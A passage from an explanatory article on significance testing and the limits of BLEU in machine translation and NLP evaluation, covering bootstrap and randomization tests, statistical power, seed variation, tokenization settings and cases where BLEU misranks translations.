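| 90 to 94.9% | 363 | 95% |
| 80 to 89.9% | 520 | 88% |
| 70 to 79.9% | 324 | 77% |
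| 60 to 69.9% | 253 | 72% |
| 50 to 59.9% | 261 | 52% |

In the 2,419 comparisons where one system led in at least 95 percent of the redraws, the leader was really the worse system only about 10 times. At the 70 percent level, nearly a quarter of the leaders in Koehn's data were the worse system. A year later, Riezler and Maxwell complained that researchers were reporting gaps as small as 0.3 BLEU points with only 70 percent confidence.

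These accuracy figures depend on which systems Koehn compared. All nine pairs really differ, most of them by more than a point, so the experiment can't measure how often the bootstrap finds a difference between equal systems. For the pair that was half a point apart, about 6 of the 27 significant results with 100 sentences favoured the worse system. A researcher who mostly tests tiny improvements should expect an error rate closer to 6 in 27 than to 10 in 2,419.

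### Results on other kinds of text

Koehn's small test sets came from the same collection as the 30,000 sentences that served as the ground truth, but users often have different kinds of text. *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) measured how much this difference matters for parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences.

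The first experiment treated the Brown corpus, 24,000 sentences of varied American English, as if it were all the text that exists. It drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from the corpus and compared pairs of parsers on them with the bootstrap. Of the 942 comparisons with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, 92 percent favoured the parser that was better on the whole corpus.

They then ran the tests on one section of a *Wall Street Journal* collection and checked whether the winner was also better on other text. Among 58 pairs with p-values near 0.05, the same parser was better on a second section of the collection in 83 percent of cases and on a third in 71 percent. On the Brown corpus it was better in only 48 percent, which is no better than chance. Even when the p-value was between 0.00125 and 0.0025, the winner was better on the Brown corpus in only 73 percent of cases. These results are for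 parsers, but the bootstrap makes the same assumption about the test set when it compares translation systems.

### Is randomization safer than the bootstrap?

Riezler and Maxwell base their case against the bootstrap on an experiment in which they made several versions of a program that picks the best of 1,000 candidate translations. The versions relied on different but largely redundant clues, so their output differed slightly, but none should have been better than the others.

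They compared version 1 with each of five others on a development set of 2,000 short sentences, using the NIST metric, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams. The last row of the table shows their bootstrap p-values doubled.

| Version 1 compared with | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate randomization | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.028 |
| Bootstrap, as published | 0.014 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.013 |
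| Bootstrap, doubled | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.026 |

Riezler and Maxwell used a stricter threshold of 0.015 because they were making five comparisons. Three differences were significant under the bootstrap and none under randomization. Those three results would be Type I errors if the versions were equal, so Riezler and Maxwell recommended randomization.

Graham and colleagues found a simpler explanation, which is that Riezler and Maxwell had compared a two-sided randomization test with a bootstrap formula that is effectively one-sided. The same formula makes SacreBLEU's bootstrap p-values too small. Doubling the bootstrap p-values makes the comparison fair, and the two methods then almost agree. None of the doubled values is below 0.015.

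It is also doubtful whether the versions were equal. If they were, a valid test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, but all five randomization p-values are below 0.08. Every comparison included version 1, which may have scored unusually high or low on these sentences by chance, or may really have been different.

Graham and colleagues wanted a standard that didn't depend on assuming equality, so they collected human judgments of the systems in a 2012 translation competition. Twelve systems translated from Spanish to English (66 pairs of systems) and eleven from English to Spanish (55 pairs). Online workers gave more than 140,000 ratings of how well the translations conveyed the meaning and how fluent they were. After the researchers removed quality-check ratings and those from unreliable workers, an average of at least 1,000 ratings of each kind per system remained.

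They adjusted each worker's ratings for strictness and tested whether one system in a pair was rated significantly higher for meaning, using fluency as a tie-breaker if neither was. They then ran three tests on the metric scores (approximate randomization, the bootstrap with shifted gaps, and Koehn's counting of losses) and checked how often each test's result matched the result from the human ratings.

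| BLEU, threshold 0.05 | Agreement with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, all three tests | 53 of 66 pairs (80.3%) | 68.7 to 89.1% |
| English to Spanish, all three tests | 34 of 55 pairs (61.8%) | 47.7 to 74.6% |

The three tests agreed on every pair with BLEU, even at stricter thresholds, and differed on at most two pairs with three other metrics. This is good evidence that the choice between the bootstrap and randomization hardly matters for ordinary translation test sets, as long as both tests are one-sided or both are two-sided.

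The choice of test also can't explain the poor result for English to Spanish, where the interval includes 50 percent. Graham and colleagues write that however sophisticated a test is, "it will never make up for flaws in an underlying metric". Some of the disagreement could come from the human ratings, since a thousand or so per system can be too few to detect a small difference in quality.

### Power for BLEU comparisons

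Koehn could measure power directly because 30,000 sentences were available. Translation researchers rarely have so many, since they use most translated text for training. Card and colleagues therefore simulated test sets, in four steps:

1. They took four pairs of English-German systems and, for each sentence, measured how much the BLEU gap changed when they swapped the two systems' translations. Between 9 and 19 percent of swaps changed nothing. The other changes roughly followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and longer tails than a bell curve.
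2. They chose a true gap and a number of sentences, and drew a simulated test set of such changes.
3. They ran a randomization test on the simulated set.
4. They repeated this many times and counted how often the test gave a significant result in the right direction.

Their fitted values lead to a simple formula for the standard error of a BLEU gap:

$$
\text{SE}\approx b_0\sqrt{\frac{1-P_0}{2n}}\approx\frac{17}{\sqrt n}\ \text{BLEU points}
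$$

In this formula, *n* is the number of sentences, *P*₀ is the share of swaps that leave the score unchanged (0.125 on average), and *b*₀ measures the spread of the changes from the other swaps (25.8 on average). For 2,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.38 points. A true gap of one point is about 2.6 standard errors, and a two-sided test detects it about 75 percent of the time, which matches Card and colleagues' simulation.

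| Sentences | Smallest significant gap | True gap found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a true one-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.35 | 4.78 | 8% |
| 300 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 17% |
| 500 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 26% |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 1.07 | 75% |
| 3,000 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 89% |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.48 | over 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.11 | 0.15 | over 99% |

Koehn's results fit this well, although they come from much older systems and other languages. If the bootstrap detects a two-point gap on 65 percent of 300-sentence test sets, the standard error must be about 1 point, which again matches 17/√*n*. Koehn's other pairs were as noisy or somewhat less noisy. The invented systems A and B are a little noisier than the formula predicts, which is why they needed a gap of 1.8 points on 500 sentences.

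Halving the gap a test can detect takes four times as many sentences. By the formula, detecting a true gap of half a point with 80 percent power would take about 9,000 sentences. With 500 sentences and a true gain of half a point, any significant result would overstate the gain at least threefold, or it might show the worse system ahead, as happened with Koehn's closest pair.

They found the same problem in benchmarks scored by accuracy. On MRPC, a set of 1,725 sentence pairs for recognizing paraphrases, they estimated that a new model would need to beat the best existing one by 1.62 percentage points for 80 percent power. The papers they surveyed had claimed an average improvement of 0.63 points. They suggest that researchers consider retiring or enlarging such test sets.

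A power calculation should come before the experiment and use a gap worth detecting. Card and colleagues advise against using the observed gap. With that gap, a result at exactly p = 0.05 would always appear to have about 50 percent power, whatever the size of the test set, so the calculation would add nothing to the p-value.

### Why similar systems need smaller gaps

Whether a test detects a gap depends on more than the number of sentences. In Koehn's data, tests on 300 sentences detected the 1.5-point BLEU gap between the Spanish and Portuguese systems more often than the 1.6-point gap between the Danish and Greek systems. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related, so those two systems probably did well or badly on many of the same sentences.

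Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues looked for this effect in public competitions. One competition had 58 document summarization systems, scored with ROUGE, a word-overlap metric. They ran the bootstrap on every pair of systems and marked the pairs that came from the same research group. Many of those pairs reached high confidence at smaller score gaps than other pairs did.

This follows from the formula for paired tests. If two systems' item scores are equally spread out and their correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the standard error of the gap falls by more than half, and so does the gap needed for significance. In the lecture slides *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)*, O’Connor (2018) asks whether the pattern comes from the researchers or from paired testing working correctly. The second explanation is enough, because a group's systems usually share much of their code and training data.

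Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues also estimated how large a BLEU gap is typically enough for significance. Among pairs of German-English systems with p-values near 0.05 on 2,034 sentences, 95 percent had gaps of at most 0.37 points if the systems were unrelated and 0.28 if they were closely related. Both figures are well below the 0.75 that the formula gives for 2,000 sentences, partly because their test was one-sided and partly because these systems' gaps were evidently less noisy.

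A reader can't estimate the p-value from the score gap and the number of sentences alone. On the same test set, a half-point gain over a team's own previous model could be significant while a half-point lead over another laboratory's model isn't.

### When a tiny gap is significant

By the formula, a gap of 0.11 BLEU points would be significant on a test set of 100,000 sentences. According to *Machine Translation Weekly 94* (2021), Kenneth Heafield objected at a translation conference that bootstrap tests are misleading, in part because any difference would be significant with a large enough test set. That last claim is nearly true, because two different systems almost never have exactly the same true score.

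Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) also say testing is not enough, because the result depends on the size of the test set, but they consider it important when gaps are small. Researchers can reduce this problem by also reporting an interval for the gap, since readers can see that a gain of 0.01 to 0.23 points is small.

### Sentences from the same document

Dror and colleagues point out that most significance tests assume independent items, while language test sets often contain many sentences from the same source, document or author. This dependence can make scores vary much more between test sets. In Koehn's data, the Spanish-English system's score ranged from 21 to 37 BLEU across 100 blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 across the 100 small test sets described earlier, which Koehn formed by taking every hundredth sentence.

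Topic, style and original language usually stay the same over many consecutive sentences, so a block may be almost entirely easy or hard text. Scores ranged four times as widely for blocks as for scattered sentences. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of sentences, 300 consecutive sentences were about as informative as 20 scattered ones.

The bootstrap doesn't detect this because it redraws sentences as if they were independent. Given a single block of very easy debate, it would produce a narrow interval around a score that is far too high. Koehn's validation used the scattered test sets, so its good results may not hold for test sets made of whole articles.

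A gap between two systems suffers less than a single score, because both systems translate the same easy or hard block. But if one system is especially good at sports news, say, its advantage will recur in every sentence of a sports article. For a metric that averages sentence scores, a standard formula gives the number of independent sentences that would be equally informative:

$$
n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}
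$$

Here *m* is the number of sentences per document and *r* is the correlation between the score differences of two sentences in the same document. Suppose a test set has 100 articles of 20 sentences each and *r* is only 0.05. The 2,000 sentences then provide about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. A gap with a p-value of 0.05 under a test that assumes independence has a p-value of about 0.16 once the correlation is taken into account.

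Redrawing whole documents solves this problem. This is a form of the block bootstrap, which Zhu uses in a 2020 thesis on significance tests for language systems. The method needs a reasonable number of documents, because a test set of five long articles provides only five items to redraw.

### Many comparisons

The more comparisons a team makes, the more likely it is that at least one will be significant by accident. If *k* independent tests each have a 5 percent risk of a Type I error, the probability of at least one error is

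$$
1-(1-0.05)^k
$$

For 20 tests this is 64 percent, as with the 20 useless changes described earlier. Riezler and Maxwell give the example of a competition with 15 systems. Comparing every pair takes 105 tests, for which the formula gives 99.5 percent. This figure is approximate because the comparisons overlap, but an accidental winner would still be very likely if all 15 systems were equally good.

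The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A p-value must then be below 0.0025 with 20 tests, and below about 0.0005 with 105. This keeps the probability of one or more Type I errors at or below 5 percent, whether or not the tests are independent.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also greatly reduces power. With 2,000 sentences and 105 comparisons, the smallest significant gap rises from 0.75 to about 1.3 BLEU points, and the chance of detecting a true one-point gap falls from 75 percent to 19 percent. The usual 1,000 bootstrap redraws are also too few to establish a p-value as low as 0.0005, which the correction requires. A team can avoid much of this by deciding in advance which few comparisons matter, such as only those between its new model and the best existing one.

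Correcting for multiple comparisons requires knowing how many were made. O'Connor lists problems that significance tests don't model, including tuning a system on the test set, leaving failed experiments unpublished, and reusing a test set across many papers. If 50 teams try their ideas on the same public test set and only the successful ones publish, each published p-value may be correct for a single test even though many of the published gains are due to chance.

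### Are the tests worth running?

In 2020, Müller argued in the blog post *Statistical significance testing* that it can be "laughably easy" to get a significant result with the bootstrap. As an example, Müller compared two translation models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The paired bootstrap gave p = 0.03 in favor of one of them.

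A single pair of models is weak evidence, since even two equally good models would produce such a low p-value a few percent of the time. One model may also have been better because its training happened to go well. In that case the bootstrap result was correct for those two models, but it would be a mistake to credit the gain to a change in method. Müller recommends relying on gains that exceed the usual variation between training runs, or preferably on human evaluation. But if a team can afford neither repeated training nor human judges, Müller accepts that a significance test may be the best option.

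Marie defended significance testing in a 2022 article, *Yes, we need statistical significance testing*. Lo, Knowles and Goutte (2023), in *Beyond Correlation*, quote its objection to judging a result by the size of the gap alone: "A rule of thumb may yield correct results but can't be scientifically credible." Lo and colleagues report that most translation papers since 2018 contain no significance test, so most researchers do judge results this way. Marie examined systems from the 2021 and 2022 translation competitions and found that nearly all BLEU gaps above two points had a p-value below 0.001. Marie concluded that researchers who want to claim that level of significance for smaller gaps have to run the test.

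In *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task*, Marie (2022) also ran the paired bootstrap on every pair of competing systems in the 2022 competition, which had 185 systems and 21 translation directions. Every BLEU gap above 0.9 points was significant at the 0.05 level. The p-values came from SacreBLEU's bootstrap, so a two-sided test would probably raise that threshold to about 1.1.

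Müller and Marie disagree less than it appears, since Müller objects to treating a low p-value as proof that a method works, while Marie objects to skipping the test. A test takes seconds, so it makes sense to run one on any gap of a point or less. This is mainly because a high p-value can stop a team from announcing a gain that depends on which sentences were in the test set. Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues similarly say that significance is usually a minimum condition for calling a difference real.

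A low p-value applies only to the metric that produced it. For English-to-Russian translation, Marie found a group of systems whose BLEU scores didn't differ significantly, although almost all of them differed significantly from one another in COMET, a metric based on a language model.

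## Would the gain survive retraining or a different scoring script?

A p-value also applies only to the two sets of outputs in the test. The paired bootstrap redraws the test sentences a thousand times, but it uses the same translations every time. If a team retrained model B with a different random seed, B would translate many of the 500 sentences differently, and its score might be 31 or 33 instead of 32.

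When a model picks words at random, chance may raise its score on one sentence and lower it on the next. This adds to the scatter of the item differences, so a paired test already allows for it. But a lucky training run is slightly better on many sentences at once, so the test can't distinguish it from a better method. Wang notes that randomness in generation acts on each question separately, whereas a training seed does not.

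### Repeated runs of the same system

Older translation systems had a tuning step, in which an optimizer searched from random points for the weights that gave the highest BLEU score on a development set. Different runs often produced different weights, and Clark and colleagues measured how this affected test scores. Across 300 runs, the scores of two Chinese-English systems had standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4 BLEU points. When they tuned two German-English systems 50 times each, the standard deviations were smaller, at 0.1 and 0.2, but the average gap between the systems was only 0.2.

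They then applied approximate randomization to single runs of each system, as most researchers would. System B is the one with the better average.

| Runs compared | Chinese-English p-value | German-English p-value |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring run of A, low-scoring run of B | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Low-scoring run of A, high-scoring run of B | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

To make the result depend less on luck, Clark and colleagues included several runs in the test. The researcher tunes each system several times, translates the test set with every version, and shuffles the translations of each sentence between the two systems. With five runs per system, 95 percent of simulated Chinese-English experiments gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.034. For German-English, the range was 0.001 to 0.38, so five runs were often too few to detect a gap of 0.2. They recommend at least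 three runs, and more for small effects.

This test shuffles translations one at a time, so it can't fully account for a run that is better on many sentences at once. Each extra run also increases the reported confidence, even though more runs provide no information about other test sentences.

Researchers tended to trust only gains of more than about one BLEU point. Clark and colleagues suggest this may be partly because researchers were implicitly aware that smaller gains were often not reproducible, since scores vary from run to run.

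### How far apart can two equally good systems score?

Suppose the runs of one system vary with a standard deviation of 0.4 BLEU points, and another system is equally good and equally variable. The variances of the two scores add up, so the gap between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$
\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.57
$$

If the scores follow a bell curve, the gap will be within 1.96 times this figure, or about 1.1 points, 95 percent of the time. A single-run gain of one point falls within that range, so it could occur even if the new method does nothing. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses nearly the same rule for its main comparisons and counts a difference only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two runs.

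Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. The values in the last column are higher because a team with only its own runs must also estimate the standard deviation from them.

| Runs per system | Gap needed if the SD is known to be 0.4 | Gap needed if the runs themselves give an SD of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | cannot be estimated |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

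Variation between training runs adds to the noise from the choice of test sentences. On a typical set of 2,000 sentences, a gap of 0.75 BLEU points is significant if the outputs are treated as fixed. If the claim is about the method and each system has only one run, the threshold rises to as much as 1.3 points, and a larger test set can't bring it below about 1.1.

### Seed variation in neural models

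Pant, Newpane and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of uncertainty in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*. They fine-tuned three small language models to respond to instructions in Nepali written with Latin letters, using three seeds per model, and tested them on 1,000 items. The main score was chrF++, a variant of chrF2 that also counts matching words and word pairs. Qwen2.5-3B scored between 29.5 and 31.4, depending on the seed.

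Qwen's average was 0.09 points higher than a second model's, Llama-3.2-3B. Resampling the test items gave a 95 percent interval of −0.31 to 0.50 for this lead, while an interval based on the variation between seeds ran from −1.93 to 2.12. The third model, Gemma-2-2B, was 1.59 points behind Qwen, and this gap was significant with the first method but not with the second. The seed-based intervals are wide partly because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation. According to Pant and colleagues, the true standard deviation could be from about half to six times the one measured.

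Training noise can also be much larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. Accuracy did not improve, so for several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a 7.7-point range, larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. The choice of 1,000 test questions accounted for an error of only about ±3.4 points.

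The low-scoring run also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three fails this way. If so, a standard deviation summarizes the results poorly, and a team with two runs might never see the problem. They calculate that reliably testing their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per configuration, and testing an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, both more than they had the resources for.

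Some gains are large enough that variation between training runs doesn't matter. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) compares two designs for translating speech into speech, and measures BLEU on automatic transcripts of the spoken output. Retraining the full systems was too expensive, so the researchers trained each design three times on a tenth of the paired training data. In one English-to-Chinese setting, the designs averaged 18.7 and 14.2, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Seed noise can't plausibly explain a gap of 4.5 points, although the full systems might vary more or less than the versions trained on less data.

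The seed affects some benchmarks much more than others. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten language models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their random starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 multiple-choice questions, the final scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the standard deviation was 1.75 points, around an average score of 11.9 percent. Two such models would often differ by several points on HumanEval, and 95 percent of the time the difference would be at most 4.9 points, or eight tasks.

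These ten models saw their training data in the same order. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) likewise found large differences between models with 1.3 billion parameters when only the starting weights varied, so fixing the data order is not enough to make a single run reliable.

A paired test can be adequate for one benchmark and misleading for another. Wang ran paired tests on many pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If training noise did not matter, about 5 percent of the pairs would have p-values below 0.05. More pairs than that were significant on the question-answering benchmark Natural Questions, and fewer were on HellaSwag. In *Statistical significance testing*, Müller ran the same experiment on a single pair of translation models with different seeds and got p = 0.03.

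Teams that can train only one model can roughly estimate the noise from its last few checkpoints, the copies saved near the end of training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that benchmarks whose scores vary more across these checkpoints also tend to vary more when the starting weights (R² = 0.82) or data order (R² = 0.86) change. Teams can use this method to identify noisy benchmarks, but not to find out that one run in three will fail.

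### Sampling several answers

Variation between sampled outputs takes much less compute to measure, because the team only has to run the same model again. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) did this 20 times for each of nine reasoning models and found that accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on two mathematics tests with only 30 and 40 problems. On the 30-problem test, one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

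Researchers can reduce this noise by sampling several answers per task and averaging their scores. In Wang's example of two models that each solve about half of the HumanEval tasks, the gap must be about 8 percentage points to be significant in a paired test with one answer per task. With averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. The remaining noise comes mostly from the choice of tasks, and more samples per task can't reduce it. They can't reduce training noise either, because all of a model's answers come from the same training run.

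### One translation, several BLEU scores

The score can also change when the output stays the same. BLEU counts matching words, so the scoring script must first split the text into words, a step called tokenization. If it separates punctuation from words, the "Geneva" in "in Geneva." matches the "Geneva" in "in Geneva on Tuesday". If it splits only at spaces, "Geneva." keeps its full stop and doesn't match.

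Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one system, online-B, in twelve translation directions with different common settings. These are the results for German to English:

| Tokenization | Capital letters kept | Everything in lower case |
|---|---|---|
| Moses tokenizer | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Moses tokenizer, hyphenated words split | 31.7 | 32.9 |
| Tokenizer in the official competition script | 33.0 | 34.2 |

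The highest score is 3.0 points above the lowest, although the translation is the same. With capital letters kept, tokenization alone changed the score by about 1.0 point on average, and by 0.5 to 1.8 points depending on the translation direction. The official tokenizer gave the highest score for German to English but the lowest for English to Russian, 32.0 instead of 33.3, so no constant converts one kind of score into another.

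The number of references matters even more. Online-B's English-Finnish output scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. The test set can also be ambiguous. Post points out that the popular 2014 English-German set exists in two versions, one with about 10 percent fewer sentences than the other.

Papers often leave out these details. Post tried to work out which settings seven influential papers had used and found the settings unclear in four, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models.

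Post wrote SacreBLEU to solve this problem. The program takes ordinary text, does its own tokenization and downloads the references for standard test sets, so researchers have no reason to alter them. It also prints a signature, a line of short codes that records the settings. In Post's example, `c.mixed` means the program kept capital letters, and `tok.13a` means it used the official 13a tokenizer. Other codes give the language pair, the test set, the number of references, the smoothing method and the program's version.

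*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a survey of 769 papers, explains that two SacreBLEU scores are comparable if they have the same signature. But it found that many papers omit the signature and that some compare SacreBLEU scores with scores from other programs.

The signature shows which settings a team used, but those settings may be unsuitable. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020) mentions that SacreBLEU uses a separate tokenizer for Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*". The default tokenizer splits off each asterisk as a separate word. The output and the reference both contain many asterisks, so the extra matches raise the example's score from 10.18 to 25.61.

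BLEU gives the same score every time for the same output, references and settings, but scores that depend on a language model may vary between runs. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) evaluates sign language translations using generated questions, and only 72 percent of the questions recurred between two runs on one of its datasets. The BLEU score was identical in all ten runs on that dataset.

### Six kinds of BLEU for code summaries

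Another problem in research on code summaries, short descriptions of what a piece of code does, is that papers use the name BLEU for different formulas. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) collects six variants from earlier papers. One pools the counts over the whole test set, as BLEU's designers intended. The other five take the average of sentence scores and differ in how they handle zero matches, which are common because summaries are short.

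They trained five models on a collection of Java methods and scored each model's summaries with all six variants. The table shows three of the variants.

| Model | Pooled counts | Sentence average, add-one smoothing | Sentence average, faulty NLTK version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rencos | 41.0 | 46.8 | 58.6 |
| NCS | 36.9 | 45.2 | 57.1 |
| Astattgru | 27.1 | 32.0 | 50.9 |
| CodeNN | 26.0 | 33.1 | 52.0 |
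| Deepcom | 12.1 | 21.2 | 40.2 |

Deepcom's summaries score 12 or 40 depending on the BLEU formula. Astattgru beats CodeNN by 1.1 points with pooled counts, but CodeNN is ahead with the five other variants. Rencos leads NCS by 4.1 points with pooled counts but by 1.6 with either of the sentence averages in the table, so its gain would meet a two-point threshold with pooled counts but not with those averages.

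The last column comes from a bug in NLTK, a popular language-processing toolkit. Some versions ignored any n-gram precision that was zero and took the geometric mean of the rest. The Geneva paraphrase from earlier, which should score 0 without smoothing, would get well over 30 in those versions. When Shi and colleagues scored CodeNN's summaries with later versions, the result fell from 51.98 to 26.32. They also reported and fixed a bug in one of NLTK's smoothing methods that could produce precisions of more than 700 percent for very short outputs.

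To find the best variant, they asked five people with programming experience to rate 300 summaries for similarity in meaning to the reference. The average of sentence-level BLEU scores, computed with NLTK's smoothing method 4, agreed best with the ratings. For samples of 100 summaries, its rank correlation with the ratings (Kendall's tau) was 0.65, compared with 0.37 for pooled BLEU. This comparison may favour sentence averages because the human score for each sample was also an average over summaries.

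BLEU formulas also vary in translation research. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (2026), a study of translation for languages with little training data, averages smoothed sentence scores from NLTK and splits words only at spaces. An appendix explains this, but a reader who sees only the "BLEU" column could easily assume that its scores are comparable with SacreBLEU's.

### Why copied scores can't be tested

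Researchers often copy an older system's score from its original paper instead of running the system again. When Shi and colleagues ran Deepcom and Astattgru on the same data, Astattgru scored higher on all six BLEU variants. A table of scores copied from the original papers would have shown Deepcom far ahead, with a BLEU score of 38.17 to Astattgru's 19.61.

These errors can spread. Shi and colleagues describe a paper that copied scores from an earlier one, although the two papers used different code to compute BLEU. A third paper then copied scores from the second and didn't release its own code, so readers can't check how it computed its new scores.

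Even if a copied score was computed with the right settings, it can't be used in a paired test. The bootstrap and approximate randomization both require the older system's translations, or at least its n-gram counts for each sentence, and neither can be recovered from a single number like 30.0.

A researcher could at best run an unpaired test, assuming the old score is about as noisy as the new one. If the two systems' scores correlate at 0.5, as Koehn's data suggest, using an unpaired test raises the smallest significant gap on 2,000 sentences from 0.75 to about 1.1 points. A hidden difference in tokenization could easily produce a gap that large.

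Publishing the outputs solves both problems. With a text file containing one translation per line, anyone can score the old and new systems with the same program, run a paired test, or apply a metric invented after the older paper came out. Marie needed the outputs of all the competing systems to test every pair in the 2022 translation competition. Wang asks the maintainers of AI leaderboards to release their results for each question, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can measure the noise.

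A single output file still comes from a single training run. If the original team trained its system with three seeds and published all three files, later researchers could also check whether their gain is larger than the variation between those runs, without retraining the older system.

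## What does BLEU miss in translations and other text?

A BLEU gain that holds on new sentences, after retraining and with identical scoring settings does not by itself show that quality improved. Researchers treat it as a gain in quality because BLEU scores have often risen and fallen with human ratings. The paper that introduced BLEU provided the first evidence of this.

Papineni and colleagues used BLEU to score five sets of English translations of Chinese news, three from commercial systems and two from human translators. Ten bilingual Chinese speakers and the ten native English speakers mentioned earlier rated a sample of the translations. Across the five sets, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' average ratings and 0.96 with the bilingual group's, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

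These figures are less impressive than they look, because much of the correlation comes from the difference between machines and people in 2002, which any reader would have noticed. The three systems scored between 5 and 9 BLEU, and the two translators scored 19 and 26. There are also only five data points, and by the usual formula, a measured correlation of 0.96 is then compatible with a true one of about 0.5.

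BLEU had practical advantages too. Papineni (2002) called it "cheap, fast, and good" in a conference abstract, and the first two are hard to dispute. Once the references exist, scoring a new system takes seconds, while human evaluation must be repeated for each one. The scores are reproducible, and because BLEU needs no trained model, they can't be biased toward the languages or styles in a model's training data. Two years later, Koehn described a field where researchers relied on automatic scores instead of human judgment and took a rise in BLEU as evidence of better translation.

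### How a worse translation can score higher

BLEU gives no credit for a valid paraphrase. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives a real example, in which the reference translation said that an Iranian politician would boycott a conference. One translation used "will not attend" instead of "would boycott", and its two judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for both meaning and fluency. Another left out the boycott and got 3 and 2 for both.

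The translation without the boycott matched 27 single words, 20 word pairs, 15 three-word sequences and 10 four-word sequences. The other matched 24, 19, 15 and 12. If neither loses points for length, the worse translation scores about 60 BLEU and the better one about 57.

BLEU also weights all words equally, regardless of how much they affect the meaning. Suppose the reference is "patients should not take this drug with alcohol". One system leaves out "not", and another writes "medicine" instead of "drug". The dangerous translation without "not" scores 61, while the harmless one scores 59. Leaving out "not" lowers the brevity penalty to 0.87 but breaks few sequences, because all the other words still match. The word "medicine" breaks eight longer sequences, as "monday" did in the Geneva example.

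If a word in a translation matches nothing in the references, replacing it with another unmatched word doesn't change the BLEU score. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that in one system's output, "black" and "helicopters" could replace the unmatched words "when" and "taken" with no effect on the score.

Word order matters only within short sequences. BLEU checks whether a sequence occurs in a reference, but not whether it is in the right part of the sentence. Callison-Burch and colleagues show how much freedom this leaves, using a translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami:

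1. The translation has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 of its 17 word pairs occur in a reference.
2. Cutting the sentence at the seven pairs that don't match leaves eight pieces.
3. Every matching sequence lies inside one of these pieces, so the pieces can go in any order without losing a match.
4. Eight pieces have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, all of which score at least as high as the original.

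One of them begins "which will he was, when taken". Some longer translations in the same evaluation had more than 10⁷³ orders.

No real system shuffles its output like this, and Callison-Burch and colleagues present the count as a theoretical point. It shows how much translations with the same score can differ, but not how often BLEU misleads in practice. The count also shrinks as translations improve, because an output that matches a reference perfectly has only one piece.

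BLEU can also give long matches more weight than mostly correct vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which one system gets every word right but usually in the wrong order, and another gets about a third of the text right and fails on the rest.

| | Every word right | About a third right |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Two-word sequences | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Three-word sequences | 0.11 | 0.28 |
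| Four-word sequences | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.29 |

(The precisions in the last column actually work out to 0.30.) Because BLEU multiplies the four precisions, only the ratios between the systems matter. The system with every word right is ahead by a factor of 2.9 on single words but behind by factors of 1.5, 2.5 and 4.3 on the longer sequences, which multiply to about 17.

A ten-point lead is clearly too much for the translation with a third of its words right, since it is missing most of the content. Zhang and colleagues also find it hard to believe that this translation is better at all. That is less obvious than they suggest, because a text in which four out of five pairs of neighbouring words don't belong together could be very hard to read.

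Weighting n-grams differently doesn't necessarily help. In NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rare n-grams, single words accounted for about 80 percent of one system's score and five-word sequences for 0.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that NIST gives hardly any credit for correct word order, while BLEU gives too much credit for a few long matches.

### Significant gaps in the wrong direction

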